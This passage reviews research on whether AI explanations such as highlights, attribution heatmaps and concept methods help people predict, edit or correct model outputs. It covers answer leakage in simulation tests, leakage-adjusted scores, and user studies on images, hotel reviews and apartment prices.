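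In a forward-simulation test, though, revealing the model's answer invalidates the score, however good the explanation is. The facts about horses would also help a reader with a question about someone else riding a horse, while "The answer is True" would help only with the original question. The scores can't show this difference if the test presents each text only with its own question.

Encoding is a fault in the explanation itself, because the highlights depend on something they don't show. In an example from Puli and colleagues, a review reads "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A method could work out from "not great" that the reviewer disliked the film, then highlight "terrible" because that word usually appears in bad reviews. A reader would correctly predict "negative", but might then wrongly expect the same output for "My day was terrible, but the movie was good."

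A simplified version of another of their examples shows how much accuracy can drop without the explanation. A model receives three coin flips, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It outputs $a$ if $c = 1$ and $b$ if $c = 0$. The explanation highlights whichever of $a$ and $b$ the model used, but never $c$. While the highlight is visible, people can copy the highlighted value and score 100%. Without it, someone who has learned only that $a$ and $b$ matter is right when the two agree, which is half the time, and has to guess otherwise. They score 75% on average, although the rule is simple enough to learn.

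### Adding up the bars

Rawshan and colleagues recorded how people reason with such displays. Before their online experiment, they asked 20 undergraduates to think aloud while predicting a classifier's outputs in two sessions of ten cases each. Each student worked under two of three conditions: no chart, an importance chart without directions, or an attribution chart with directions. Students predicted the output without a chart, predicted again with one if their session included charts, and then saw the answer.

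Students without charts settled on a few columns that seemed important and ignored the rest. Those with importance charts used three strategies. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values in the columns with the longest bars. Others worked out from experience which output each column made more likely, then added up the bars. Some looked only at the pattern of bars, for instance predicting one type of wine whenever vinegar taint mattered more than alcohol. The last strategy is unreliable because a column's importance depends on its value.

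With attribution charts, all the students ended up adding the bars. One explained that "there is more blue [Label 1] influence, so I will choose Label 1". This works because the bars roughly add up to the model's score.

The table shows how many percentage points each group's accuracy in the online experiment differed from that of the group that never saw explanations. Each dataset had five columns. Bold marks differences that were significant at the 5% level in the pairwise comparisons.

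| Data | Attribution chart visible | Importance chart visible | Attribution chart removed | Importance chart removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | **+17.4** | **+11.7** | +11.3 | +5.3 |
| Forest type | **+36.7** | +3.7 | −1.4 | +0.6 |
| Wine quality | **+22.5** | +4.1 | +5.4 | **+7.8** |

The effect of leakage is clearest in the forest data, where the whole advantage of attribution charts disappeared when people could no longer see them. These charts used SHAP, whose scores plus a constant add up exactly to the model's score. LIME's scores only approximate the model's score, which may be why visible charts helped less on the other two datasets.

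To find out how the online participants reasoned, Rawshan and colleagues wrote a computer model of each strategy, based on recalling similar past cases, and chose the one that best fitted each participant's 18 test predictions. Random guessing best fitted about 14% of participants. Among the rest, adding up the bars best fitted everyone who could see an attribution chart. After the charts disappeared, 32% to 65% of participants still fitted this strategy, depending on the dataset, but had to estimate the bars from memory. The others went back to watching a few columns.

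Leakage at test can't directly explain the results in the last two columns of the table, because participants had no chart to read. Five of the six differences are positive, and they average about 5 points. This is some evidence that people learned something from the charts, although only one difference is significant. Leakage may still have contributed indirectly, because the two test phases came in random order. Some people had therefore already used their charts to work out the likely outputs for 18 extra cases, which the no-explanation group could not do. The gains also apply only to people who can already read such charts, since the comprehension check excluded 165 of the 500 people recruited.

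### Hiding the explanation or changing the input

The most direct remedy is to remove explanations at test time. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested this remedy with a trivial explanation designed to reveal the model's answer. They trained "student" language models to imitate a classifier of film reviews, with highlighted words available only during training. The trivial explanation highlighted the first 10% of words when the classifier's output was positive and the next 10% when it was negative, so it would reveal every answer if shown at test time. A student trained on 1,000 reviews with these highlights matched the classifier on 82.8% of new reviews, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without highlights and 93.9% for one trained with highlights based on the classifier's own attention weights.

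The remedy still needs a placebo. With one simpler type of student, the trivial highlights raised accuracy from 71.1% to 77.4%, but random highlights raised it to 75.8%, so most of the gain did not come from what the highlights contained.

Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar test with 30 crowdworkers. Each read 40 reviews with highlights, then predicted the classifier's output on 20 reviews without highlights, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Average accuracy was 68% after LIME explanations, 69% after attention-based ones and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was significant. The results show no sign that the explanations helped, though a test with about ten people per group could have missed a moderate benefit.

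Hiding explanations makes the test harder in another way, because an accurate LIME explanation of one output may not give people a rule for other inputs. In counterfactual simulation, participants predict the model's output only for an edited version of the explained input, and the explanation can stay on screen. A participant who subtracts a word's LIME weight because the edit removed that word is using the explanation as intended, but may still predict the wrong output.

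Leakage can return if the explanation contains edited inputs. For the review of a "bittersweet film", Hase and Bansal's decision-boundary method displayed the altered sentence "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events" and its negative output. The test item was a different edit of the same review, also with a negative output. Hase and Bansal thought it was hard to tell whether the two edits were similar in ways that mattered to the model. If the edits had been nearly identical, participants could have copied the displayed output. A study that uses such explanations should therefore choose test edits that differ substantially from the displayed ones.

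### Adjusting the score for leakage

Neither remedy suits a written explanation whose value lies in its account of one particular output. Hase and colleagues leave such explanations in place and adjust the score. They train a language model as the simulator and have it predict each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone and from both. Let $A_i$ be 1 if the prediction from both is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $B_i$ be the same for the input alone. The leakage indicator $k_i$ is 1 if the explanation alone gives the right output. They compute the average improvement separately for the $n_1$ leaking and $n_0$ non-leaking explanations, then weight the two groups equally:

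$$\mathrm{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i=k}(A_i - B_i), \qquad \mathrm{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\mathrm{LAS}_0 + \mathrm{LAS}_1\bigr)$$

LAS stands for leakage-adjusted simulatability. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the model's answer and raise accuracy in their group from 60% to 100%, while the other ten raise it from 60% to 70%. The overall gain is 37 points. LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is the average of 40 and 10, or 25 points.

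The adjustment changed their results a lot. On the sentence task, the simulator was 99.97% accurate with explanations from a model that wrote them after choosing an output, but the LAS was only 4.3 points, about the same as for human explanations. With explanations from a version that wrote them without access to the output, the simulator was 93.7% accurate and the LAS was −15.8.

These scores still don't isolate what an explanation adds apart from the answer. In the leaking group, the simulator can read the answer from the explanation but not from the input alone, so the difference between its two predictions includes the effect of the leak. In the example above, "The answer is B" would score the same 40 points as a careful argument for B. The non-leaking group has the opposite bias, because it contains only explanations from which the simulator guessed wrong. Hase and colleagues report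 that the low score of −15.8 came from non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator, but the way they formed the group probably explains part of this result.

The indicator is also imperfect. Three of the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items. They could work out the output from 87 (41%) of the 214 explanations that the language model had classed as non-leaking. In a separate survey, crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked, while LAS was not clearly related to the ratings. A study that selects explanations by how much people like them may therefore select for leakage.

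If every explanation leaks, the nonleaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. Pruthi and colleagues add that if all but one leak, the score can be high even when the explanations are trivial, because the one that doesn't leak determines half of the score. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises a similar concern about data with frequent leakage, and by the estimates above, most human explanations leak.

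Two later scores try to measure only what a rationale adds. *REV* (2022) compares it with a "vacuous" rationale that merely restates the question and answer as a sentence, such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse." Jiang and colleagues object that the restatement often already determines the answer, which leaves almost nothing for the real rationale to add. Their own method, RORA, discounts the leaking words. A small model first learns to guess the answer from the rationale alone, and the words it depends on most are the suspected leaks $R_L$. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, and an evaluation model trained on all the versions learns to ignore them. The score is the reduction in uncertainty about the answer $Y$, given the question $X$, that comes from the rest of the rationale $R$:

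$$S(R) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X,\ R \setminus R_L)$$

Jiang and colleagues compared the scores on yes-or-no questions like the one about Chuck Norris. The columns are on different scales, so scores can be compared only within a column.

| Rationale | LAS | *REV* | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts and the answer | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Restated question and answer | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
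| Answer only | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

LAS ranks the empty restatement above the facts, and REV gives its highest score to the bare answer. Only RORA ranks both fact-based rationales first, and adding the answer barely changes its score. But RORA relies on the small model to detect giveaways but not genuine reasons, and a short, decisive fact could be both. It also scores rationales against the correct answer. To use it in a simulation study, researchers would have to replace that answer with the explained model's output, and a persuasive rationale for that output could still score well without describing how the model reached it.

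## When attribution maps help people predict image models

A heatmap of one photograph helps in a forward-simulation test only if people can learn something from it about what the model will do with another. In the early experiments, they rarely could.

### Small effects in the early studies

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested how well people could predict a model that answers questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. Each of the 280 crowdworkers got one question, such as "Is it raining?", and 100 images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

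Workers who saw the model's answer after each practice guess later predicted 51% of its exact answers in the test, compared with 21% for workers without this feedback. They learned, for instance, that the model was bad at counting and that it answered "What time is it?" with words like "daytime". Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM heatmaps, maps of the model's attention, and bars showing its confidence in its top five answers (without naming them). These explanations made no significant difference, with or without feedback, even though workers in most conditions could see the explanation of the output they were predicting.

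The study spread 280 workers over many conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The heatmaps did contain some usable information. A small neural network predicted the model's failures with 65% accuracy from the question and the image, and 73% when Grad-CAM maps replaced the image, though it trained on far more than 50 examples. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in the explanations.

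Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that heatmaps improved people's predictions. Their 64 participants, all with technical backgrounds, predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For every test photograph, they could study 12 similar ones with the network's outputs. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12, but nobody saw a heatmap of the test photograph. Accuracy was 60.7% with heatmaps and 55.1% without (p = .045).

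That is less than one extra correct answer out of 14. Alqaraawi and colleagues also report accuracy by type of output, for all participants together and, in their conclusion, for what appears to be the group with heatmaps. Subtracting one from the other gives the group without:

| What the network did | Test photographs | Accuracy with heatmaps | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected the animal | 6 | 80% | 79% |
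| Missed the animal | 4 | 44% | 30% |
| Detected an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 49% | 45% |

The heatmaps hardly affected predictions of correct detections, and about 4 of the 5.6 points came from four photographs. Everyone judged the same 14 images, and the significance test accounts only for differences between people, so a different set of photographs could easily have given a different result.

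In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021), explanations also helped people predict a network's errors. Participants saw photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and guessed which of two labels the network had chosen. One group saw only the photograph. Another also saw four example images, selected to be informative, with heatmaps on all five pictures. Accuracy was higher with explanations when the network was wrong (44.0% against 32.5%) but lower when it was right (78.9% against 85.3%). Yang and colleagues think people start out assuming that the network will classify an image as they would, and that explanations make them less sure of this.

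Whether that is an improvement depends on how often the network is wrong. Two thirds of the outputs in the experiment were errors, and participants' overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0%. If the network were right 90% of the time, the same calculation would give about 80% accuracy without explanations and 75% with them. The two accuracies would be equal only if the network were wrong about 36% of the time.

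Heatmaps can also make errors harder to predict. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told crowdworkers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph and asked them to pick the label it had given from five options. In the better controlled of their two experiments, accuracy was 73% without heatmaps and 63% with them. For mistakes between things that look alike, it was 84% without and 66% with. But the other four options were random labels from the 1,000 in ImageNet, so workers could usually find the answer by choosing whatever looked most like the photograph. That requires no understanding of the classifier, and the five heatmaps may have distracted workers from doing it.

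### Colin and colleagues' experiment

These studies used different tasks, and most showed heatmaps of the test images, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Colin and colleagues ran one experiment in three scenarios to find out when attribution maps help. They recruited 1,150 people online and excluded anyone who failed a practice session, a quiz on the instructions or later attention checks, which left about 240 people per scenario for analysis. Everyone took the same practice session with explanations, including the people who would not see any afterwards, so excluding those who failed it should not favour one group.

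Each person took part in only one of eight conditions, with about 30 people in each. One group saw no explanations, and six groups each saw maps from a different attribution method. The remaining group saw placebo explanations, which were maps computed without the model that highlighted whatever stands out visually in a photograph.

In each of the experiment's three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's outputs and their group's maps, then predicted the model's outputs for seven new photographs. Participants never saw a map of a test photograph, although some later papers say they did. The confusion may come from a panel that kept the current round's five training examples available during the test so that people didn't have to memorise them. *Keeping Parts Honest*, by contrast, measures whether people can predict a model's output from the explanation of that output,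 so explanations that leak the output can raise its scores.

Colin and colleagues' score, Utility, is the ratio of accuracy with explanations to accuracy without them. They define the overall score as the area under the curve of this ratio plotted against the number of training examples, but their published values match a simpler calculation, the mean accuracy over the three rounds divided by the mean baseline accuracy. In the husky and wolf scenario, people who studied Grad-CAM maps scored 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1%, an average of 82.5%. The baseline group scored 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9%, an average of 61.6%. Grad-CAM's Utility is therefore 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34, and its explanation gain is 20.9 points.

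The highest possible Utility ratio depends on the baseline. Perfect predictions would give a Utility of 1.62 with a baseline of 61.6%, but only 1.11 with a baseline of 90%. This makes Utility awkward to compare between scenarios, so the table below uses percentage points.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

In the husky scenario, Colin and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs chosen so that it would learn to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the leaf scenario, a network sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape, so participants had to notice details such as veins and margins. The fox scenario used a standard ImageNet network that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. Half of the husky and fox examples were classification errors, so a participant who always named the animal correctly would score only 50%.

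The top row gives the accuracy of the group without explanations. The other rows give each other group's difference from that accuracy, in points, with significant gains in bold.

| Condition | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo map | −3.0 | +1.6 | −3.8 |
| Gradient map | +4.0 | **+9.6** | +0.1 |
| Gradient times input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
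| Integrated Gradients | +9.5 | **+8.3** | −1.3 |
| SmoothGrad | **+12.4** | **+9.8** | −4.4 |
| Occlusion | **+13.3** | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| Grad-CAM | **+20.9** | +7.4 | −6.3 |

(Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the model's score changes.)

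Grad-CAM's effect on huskies is one of the clearest positive results in this literature. Grad-CAM beat the placebo by about 24 points, so extra attention can't explain the effect. Participants had no map during the test, so they couldn't have copied their answers from one. The result is also plausible because once people know that the background matters, they can apply that to any new photograph.

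No method was best in every case. Gradient maps gave the smallest gain on huskies but were among the best on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that how well a method works depends on the size of the feature the model relies on. A gradient map shows a broad area like a snowy background as scattered specks that are hard to interpret, but it can pick out a thin vein. Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid, which suits backgrounds better than veins. If they are right, someone choosing a method would need to know roughly what the model relies on, which the method is supposed to reveal.

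None of the methods helped with the foxes. Each group gave only about 630 answers, so chance could move a difference in scores by at least 5 points either way, and a small benefit from one method remains possible. But participants scored below the baseline with five of the six methods and level with it on the sixth, which makes a general benefit unlikely.

The placebo group's scores were also too close to the baseline to show that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The group scored 3 to 4 points below the baseline on huskies and foxes and slightly above it on leaves. Colin and colleagues nonetheless draw that conclusion, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) repeats it.

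### Why faithfulness did not predict usefulness

The maps may have failed on foxes because they were less faithful there. Colin and colleagues tested this with a common measure called Deletion, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and records how fast the model's score drops. The score should drop quickly if those pixels matter to the model.

By this measure, the maps of the foxes were about as faithful as the others. Across methods, the relationship between faithfulness and Utility was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least useful methods on huskies and leaves were among the most faithful. Two other faithfulness measures predicted Utility no better. Colin and colleagues even suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness makes explanations less useful.

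In Colin and colleagues' study, a method's Deletion score correlated only weakly with how much the method helped people. That is a good reason not to choose an explanation by its Deletion score, but it is little evidence of whether people would do better with a more faithful version of the same map. Explanations helped only in the husky and leaf scenarios, which leaves 12 combinations of method and scenario. The six methods also differ in much more than faithfulness. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, gradient maps are speckled, and either property could affect how well people use them. The Deletion score itself depends on what replaces the removed pixels, and Colin and colleagues mention the criticism that such measures favour methods that use the same replacement internally. Testing whether a more faithful map helps requires varying a heatmap's accuracy and keeping everything else the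 same, as Baer and colleagues did.

Colin and colleagues also checked whether some maps were too complicated, using compressed file size as a rough measure. On huskies, simpler maps tended to have higher Utility. But the fox maps were no more complicated than the others, so complexity didn't explain the failure either.

### Where the model looks and what it sees there

Their preferred explanation is that an attribution map shows which part of an image influences the model, but not which feature of that part matters. People can't tell from a heatmap over a fox's ears whether the model responds to pointed ears, rounded ears or the width of their base. This doesn't matter with huskies, because people can see that the highlighted background is snow.

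If this is right, maps should fail when the highlighted parts of the two classes look alike. For every method and scenario, Colin and colleagues took the most highlighted patches from images of each class and measured how similar they looked, using a standard measure that approximates human judgements. The similarity scores were 0.24 to 0.31 for huskies and wolves, 0.28 to 0.44 for leaves, and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Greater similarity went with lower Utility, with a correlation of about −0.75 over all 18 combinations, calculated from their published figures.

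Much of this apparently strong correlation reflects differences between the three scenarios that the 18 points come from. The fox scenario differs from the others in its network and photographs as well as in how similar the patches look, and it may have no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. Within the scenarios, the correlations are about −0.97 for huskies, −0.62 for leaves and −0.31 for foxes. With six methods in each scenario, only the husky correlation is statistically significant.

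Even the husky correlation has a simpler explanation. Snow and grass look very different, so a method that correctly highlights the background will get a low similarity score and help people predict the classifier. A method that mistakenly highlights the animal will get a higher score and help less. In that case, the score measures whether the map highlights the right part of the image.

The leaf results also conflict with Colin and colleagues' suggestion that attribution maps may stop being useful above some level of similarity, no matter how faithful they are. On leaves, Integrated Gradients had a similarity score of 0.411, slightly higher than any score on foxes, but it raised accuracy by 8.3 points, a significant gain.

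### Adding the missing information

A more direct test is to give people the "what" and see whether they improve. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, developed a concept method for this purpose, and several of them had worked on the earlier experiment. CRAFT cuts images of a class into crops and records the network's internal activity for each one in a table $A$, with one row per crop. It then looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product comes close to $A$:

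$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert A - U W^{T} \rVert^2$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activity, called a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. CRAFT shows what a concept means by displaying the crops where it is strongest. It estimates each concept's importance by randomly weakening the concepts and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the network's output depends on each one. A heatmap shows where a concept appears in a given photograph.

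In one example from Fel and colleagues, a network labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heatmap highlights part of the picture without explaining the mistake. CRAFT identifies two concepts, which the researchers interpret as dirt and ski pants. Both are common in photographs of shovels, the ski pants because people often wear them to clear snow.

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with the same procedure. On huskies, average accuracy was 94.5%, giving a Utility of 1.53, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM. On leaves, Utility was 1.15, slightly better than the 1.13 of the best attribution methods. On foxes it was 0.87, worse than with any attribution method or with no explanation.

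This is the opposite of what the account predicts. If people failed on the foxes because the maps lacked information about what the model saw, adding that information should have helped most there. Instead, the largest improvement came on huskies, for which showing "where" had already produced a large gain. CRAFT's concepts may still be too coarse, because crops of fox ears don't show which property of the ears matters. But without an independent way to tell when an explanation contains enough "what", any failure will seem to confirm the account.

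The figure of 1.53 also needs some caution because Fel and colleagues reused the baseline and attribution results from the earlier experiment. Their new participants were therefore not randomly assigned alongside the people they were compared with.

### A new run with different results

Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in *VisionLogic*, with new participants in every condition, and analysed data from 465 people. They compared their own method, also called VisionLogic, with CRAFT, ACE (an older concept method), a control map and no explanation. VisionLogic finds a few internal features that are enough to reproduce the model's output. It then blurs parts of the photograph until one of those features switches off, and draws boxes around the parts that caused this. Participants saw no explanations of the test images. Geng and colleagues replaced the leaf photographs,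 which were no longer available, with photographs of otters and beavers.

| Condition | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 68.2% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Control map | 63.0% | 88.8% | 79.7% |
| ACE | 68.7% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 89.4% | 78.5% |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 98.1% | 83.8% |

VisionLogic raised people's accuracy at predicting the model on huskies by 17 points over no explanation (p = .03). Its 9-point gain on otters and beavers was not statistically significant, with 22 people in the no-explanation group and 18 in the VisionLogic group. On foxes, none of the explanation methods beat the no-explanation baseline.

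CRAFT's Utility on huskies fell from 1.53 to 0.89. To make the comparison fair, Geng and colleagues displayed every method's output as boxes on the photograph, which probably removed much of what made CRAFT's concepts understandable, so the drop isn't a clean failure to replicate. VisionLogic's boxes succeeded on huskies, which also fits the view that when the clue is in the background, people only need to know where to look.

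It is unclear whether the control map is a placebo or a real attribution method. Geng and colleagues call it a bottom-up saliency map, like the earlier placebo, but they cite the work that introduced gradient maps.

A bigger problem with the fox results is that the baseline was about 86%, compared with about 60% in the earlier experiment. If half of the model's outputs had been errors, people who only recognised the species would have scored around 50%. The high baseline suggests that the model was right about most of the test images, or that its errors were easy to learn. Either way, this test was different and easier, and we can learn little from it about whether explanations help people anticipate confusing errors. It also left little room to improve, since perfect accuracy would have given a Utility of only 1.17.

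### How far the results extend

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of attribution maps for images, including many that didn't ask people to predict a model. Of the 47 that compared people's performance with and without maps, 55% reported a benefit, 70% reported no effect and 30% reported harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because many studies reported different effects in different conditions. Among the studies that asked people to predict the model's output, Müller found none with consistent benefits. The most consistent benefits came from tasks where people had to detect a bias or another fault in the model.

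Müller's review makes the pattern in the three scenarios look better replicated than it is. It cites both Colin and colleagues and the CRAFT paper as evidence that attribution maps help with huskies and leaves but not with foxes. The CRAFT paper reprints its attribution results from Colin and colleagues, so Müller counts one experiment twice. For the foxes, Müller cites only one other experiment, by Shen and Huang, which used random answer options.

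The evidence on detecting bias is broader, since it includes studies that measured something other than prediction. In two experiments that Müller describes, people who saw attribution maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, though they didn't reject it completely. The maps helped when the model relied on a misleading clue in the image, but not when the fault came from wrong training labels or from weights the experimenters had reset. In those cases, participants tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its labels.

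## Predicting a model, changing its output and catching its errors

Someone might notice that a model is biased without being able to predict its output for the next photograph. Both abilities, and several others, can be described as "understanding the model", and an explanation that improves one may leave another unchanged or even make it worse. Four of these abilities matter most here. In what follows, $f(x)$ is the model's output on input $x$, and $y$ is the correct answer.

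| Ability | What the person sees | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | $x$ | naming $f(x)$ |
| Editing | $x$ and $f(x)$ | finding a permitted edit $x'$ with $f(x') \neq f(x)$ |
| Catching errors | $x$ and $f(x)$ | saying correctly whether $f(x) = y$ |
| Deciding | $x$ and $f(x)$ | answering $y$ |

If there are only two possible answers, the last two abilities are equivalent, because anyone who knows that the model is wrong also knows the right answer. With 1,000 possible labels, a person can know that the model is wrong without knowing which label is right.

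Take the invented bank classifier that rejects anyone whose debt exceeds half of their yearly income. If Nora knows only that less debt helps, she can turn a rejection into an approval by lowering the debt far enough, but she can't predict the output for applicants near the limit. If she learns the exact rule, she can predict every output. She still can't tell whether a rejected man would have repaid his loan, because the rule contains no information about that. (Describing the rule is a further ability, since some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted well but misdescribed the pattern.)

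### Editing hotel reviews

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues tested the same people on both predicting and editing. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get only about 60% of such reviews right, so participants couldn't match a model simply by knowing the correct answer. One was a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, and it was 87.8% accurate. The other was BERT, an early neural language model, which was 89.8% accurate after training on the task.

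The 173 crowdworkers, about 25 per group, each worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. A test review followed every two training reviews, which limited how much participants had to remember and for how long. For each review, they first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text so that the model became less confident in that output or, ideally, switched to the other output. The model's output and confidence updated as they edited. During training, most groups also saw highlighted words, which updated too. During the test, participants still saw the live output and confidence, but not the highlights. Edits had to preserve the guest's experience. Participants could change "My husband and I" to "We", for example, but could not add that the staff were unfriendly.

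In the table, "flipped" is the share of reviews for which participants changed the model's output. The last two columns give the average drop in the model's confidence, in points. Bold marks significant differences from the group without explanations.

| Model | Explanation during training | Outputs predicted | Flipped, training | Flipped, test | Confidence drop, training | Confidence drop, test |
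|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear | its own word weights | 54.5% | **36.7%** | 16.0% | **21.3** | 8.9 |
| BERT | none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | **23.6%** | 13.6% | **16.5** | 10.4 |
| BERT | weights from a linear imitator | 60.5% | **32.2%** | 21.3% | **22.6** | 14.9 |
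| BERT | the same weights and a list of cue words | 55.7% | **40.6%** | **31.6%** | **29.9** | **23.6** |

No explanation significantly improved prediction, even for the linear model, whose word weights describe it completely. Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones because their participants could experiment with the model. But people without explanations could experiment too, and each participant saw the model's output for about 225 versions of the reviews, so the baseline group was unusually well informed. The prediction score also combines guesses on training and test reviews, including some that people made before they had seen many explanations. For the linear model, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −2.1 to 6.7 points, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

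The word weights did help people edit during training. People who saw them flipped 36.7% of the linear model's outputs, compared with 8.2% for people who didn't. Without the highlights, most of this advantage disappeared. The remaining 3-point advantage in lowering confidence is significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text, but the interval in its table, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

Editing requires less knowledge than predicting, as the formula for a linear model shows. If $x_j$ records how often word $j$ occurs and $w_j$ is its weight, the model's score is roughly

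$$s(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

A person predicting the output has to work out whether the whole sum is positive or negative, which can depend on dozens of small weights. Deleting one occurrence of word $j$ changes the score by $-w_j$, so someone trying to change the output only needs to know a few words with large weights. Arora and colleagues explain their design in a similar way, saying that people may not grasp how everything combines but may still learn a few useful associations.

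### Local and global explanations

LIME and Integrated Gradients give local explanations, so a word's score can differ between reviews. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across inputs. To make one for BERT, Arora and colleagues collected about 13,700 more hotel reviews, recorded BERT's outputs for them and trained a linear model to imitate those outputs. The linear model matched BERT on 88.2% of these reviews, and it gives each word the same weight in every review. One group of participants saw these weights as highlights. Another group saw these highlights and a list of the 20 words that most strongly indicated each class.

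People who had studied the list flipped 31.6% of BERT's outputs in the test, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. This was the only clear improvement in editing that lasted after the explanations were removed. People who had seen only the imitator's highlights flipped 21.3%, an improvement that fell short of significance (p < .10).

LIME failed even though its highlights attracted more of participants' first edits than any other method's. Participants made 57% of their first deletions and 67% of their first substitutions among the fifth of words that LIME ranked highest. But editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by Integrated Gradients or the imitator.

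It is less certain that the list helped because it was global, since it also gave people words to insert, while LIME could only mark words already in the review. About 18% of the insertions people made in the test contained words from the list. Comparing LIME's highlights with the imitator's highlights without the list is fairer, and there the evidence for a lasting benefit is weaker.

The imitator's weights predicted BERT's output 88% of the time, but people who saw those weights as highlights, with the 40 strongest words listed, predicted it only 55.7% of the time. The weights contained enough information, but people couldn't add them up in their heads. A local explanation can work better when the model's rule is simple. In the husky experiment, for instance, people could work out from maps of single photographs that the background mattered in all of them.

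### A simple model and an overpriced apartment

If people can predict a model well, they might be expected to notice its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw a model that used two columns:

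$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

Other participants saw a model that used eight features. In each case, half the participants saw the model's weights (a "clear" model) and half saw a black box. With one exception, the experimenters chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so almost everything except the presentation was the same for all participants.

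In the first two experiments, participants studied ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new one, they guessed what price the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated what the apartment had sold for. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models priced it at about $1.5 million, far too much, because they added $350,000 for every bathroom and did not account for how few bedrooms there were.

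The table shows approximate differences in standard deviations, calculated from the published test statistics. The prediction column compares the clear two-feature model with the other three presentations. The next column compares it with the eight-feature black box, and the last compares clear models with black boxes.

| Experiment | Participants | Predicting the model | Following it on ordinary apartments | Correcting its price for the odd apartment |
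|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 0.9 better | no clear difference (p = .50) | 0.19 worse (p = .003) |
| 2 (lower prices) | 750 | 1.0 better | no clear difference (p = .63) | 0.34 worse (p < .001) |
| 3 (own estimate first) | 999 | not tested | no clear difference (p = .38) | no clear difference (p = .85) |
| 4 (two-column models only) | 800 | not tested | not tested | 0.37 worse (p < .001) |

The effect on prediction is very large. It partly measures whether participants could use a short formula on the screen, because they could see the weights while they predicted. But they also remembered some of the formula. In a pilot study, people who had seen the clear two-column model gave estimates for new apartments that were closer to the model's price, before seeing that price.

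People did not follow the clear model more than the black box on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by accepting its prices. On the odd apartment, people with clear models stayed closer to the inflated price in three of the four experiments. The same problem appeared with a real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment. It sold for $649,000, but the two-column model priced it at $1.19 million. In the first two experiments, people with no model estimated its price best, and people with clear models did worse than people with black boxes.

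Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that accurate prediction may partly explain why people with the clear two-column model made worse estimates of their own. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses of the model's price stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. People with the clear model could tell that its price would be high, and may have started from that figure. People with black-box models wrongly assumed the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed too low, and those guesses may have pulled their own estimates towards a sensible price.

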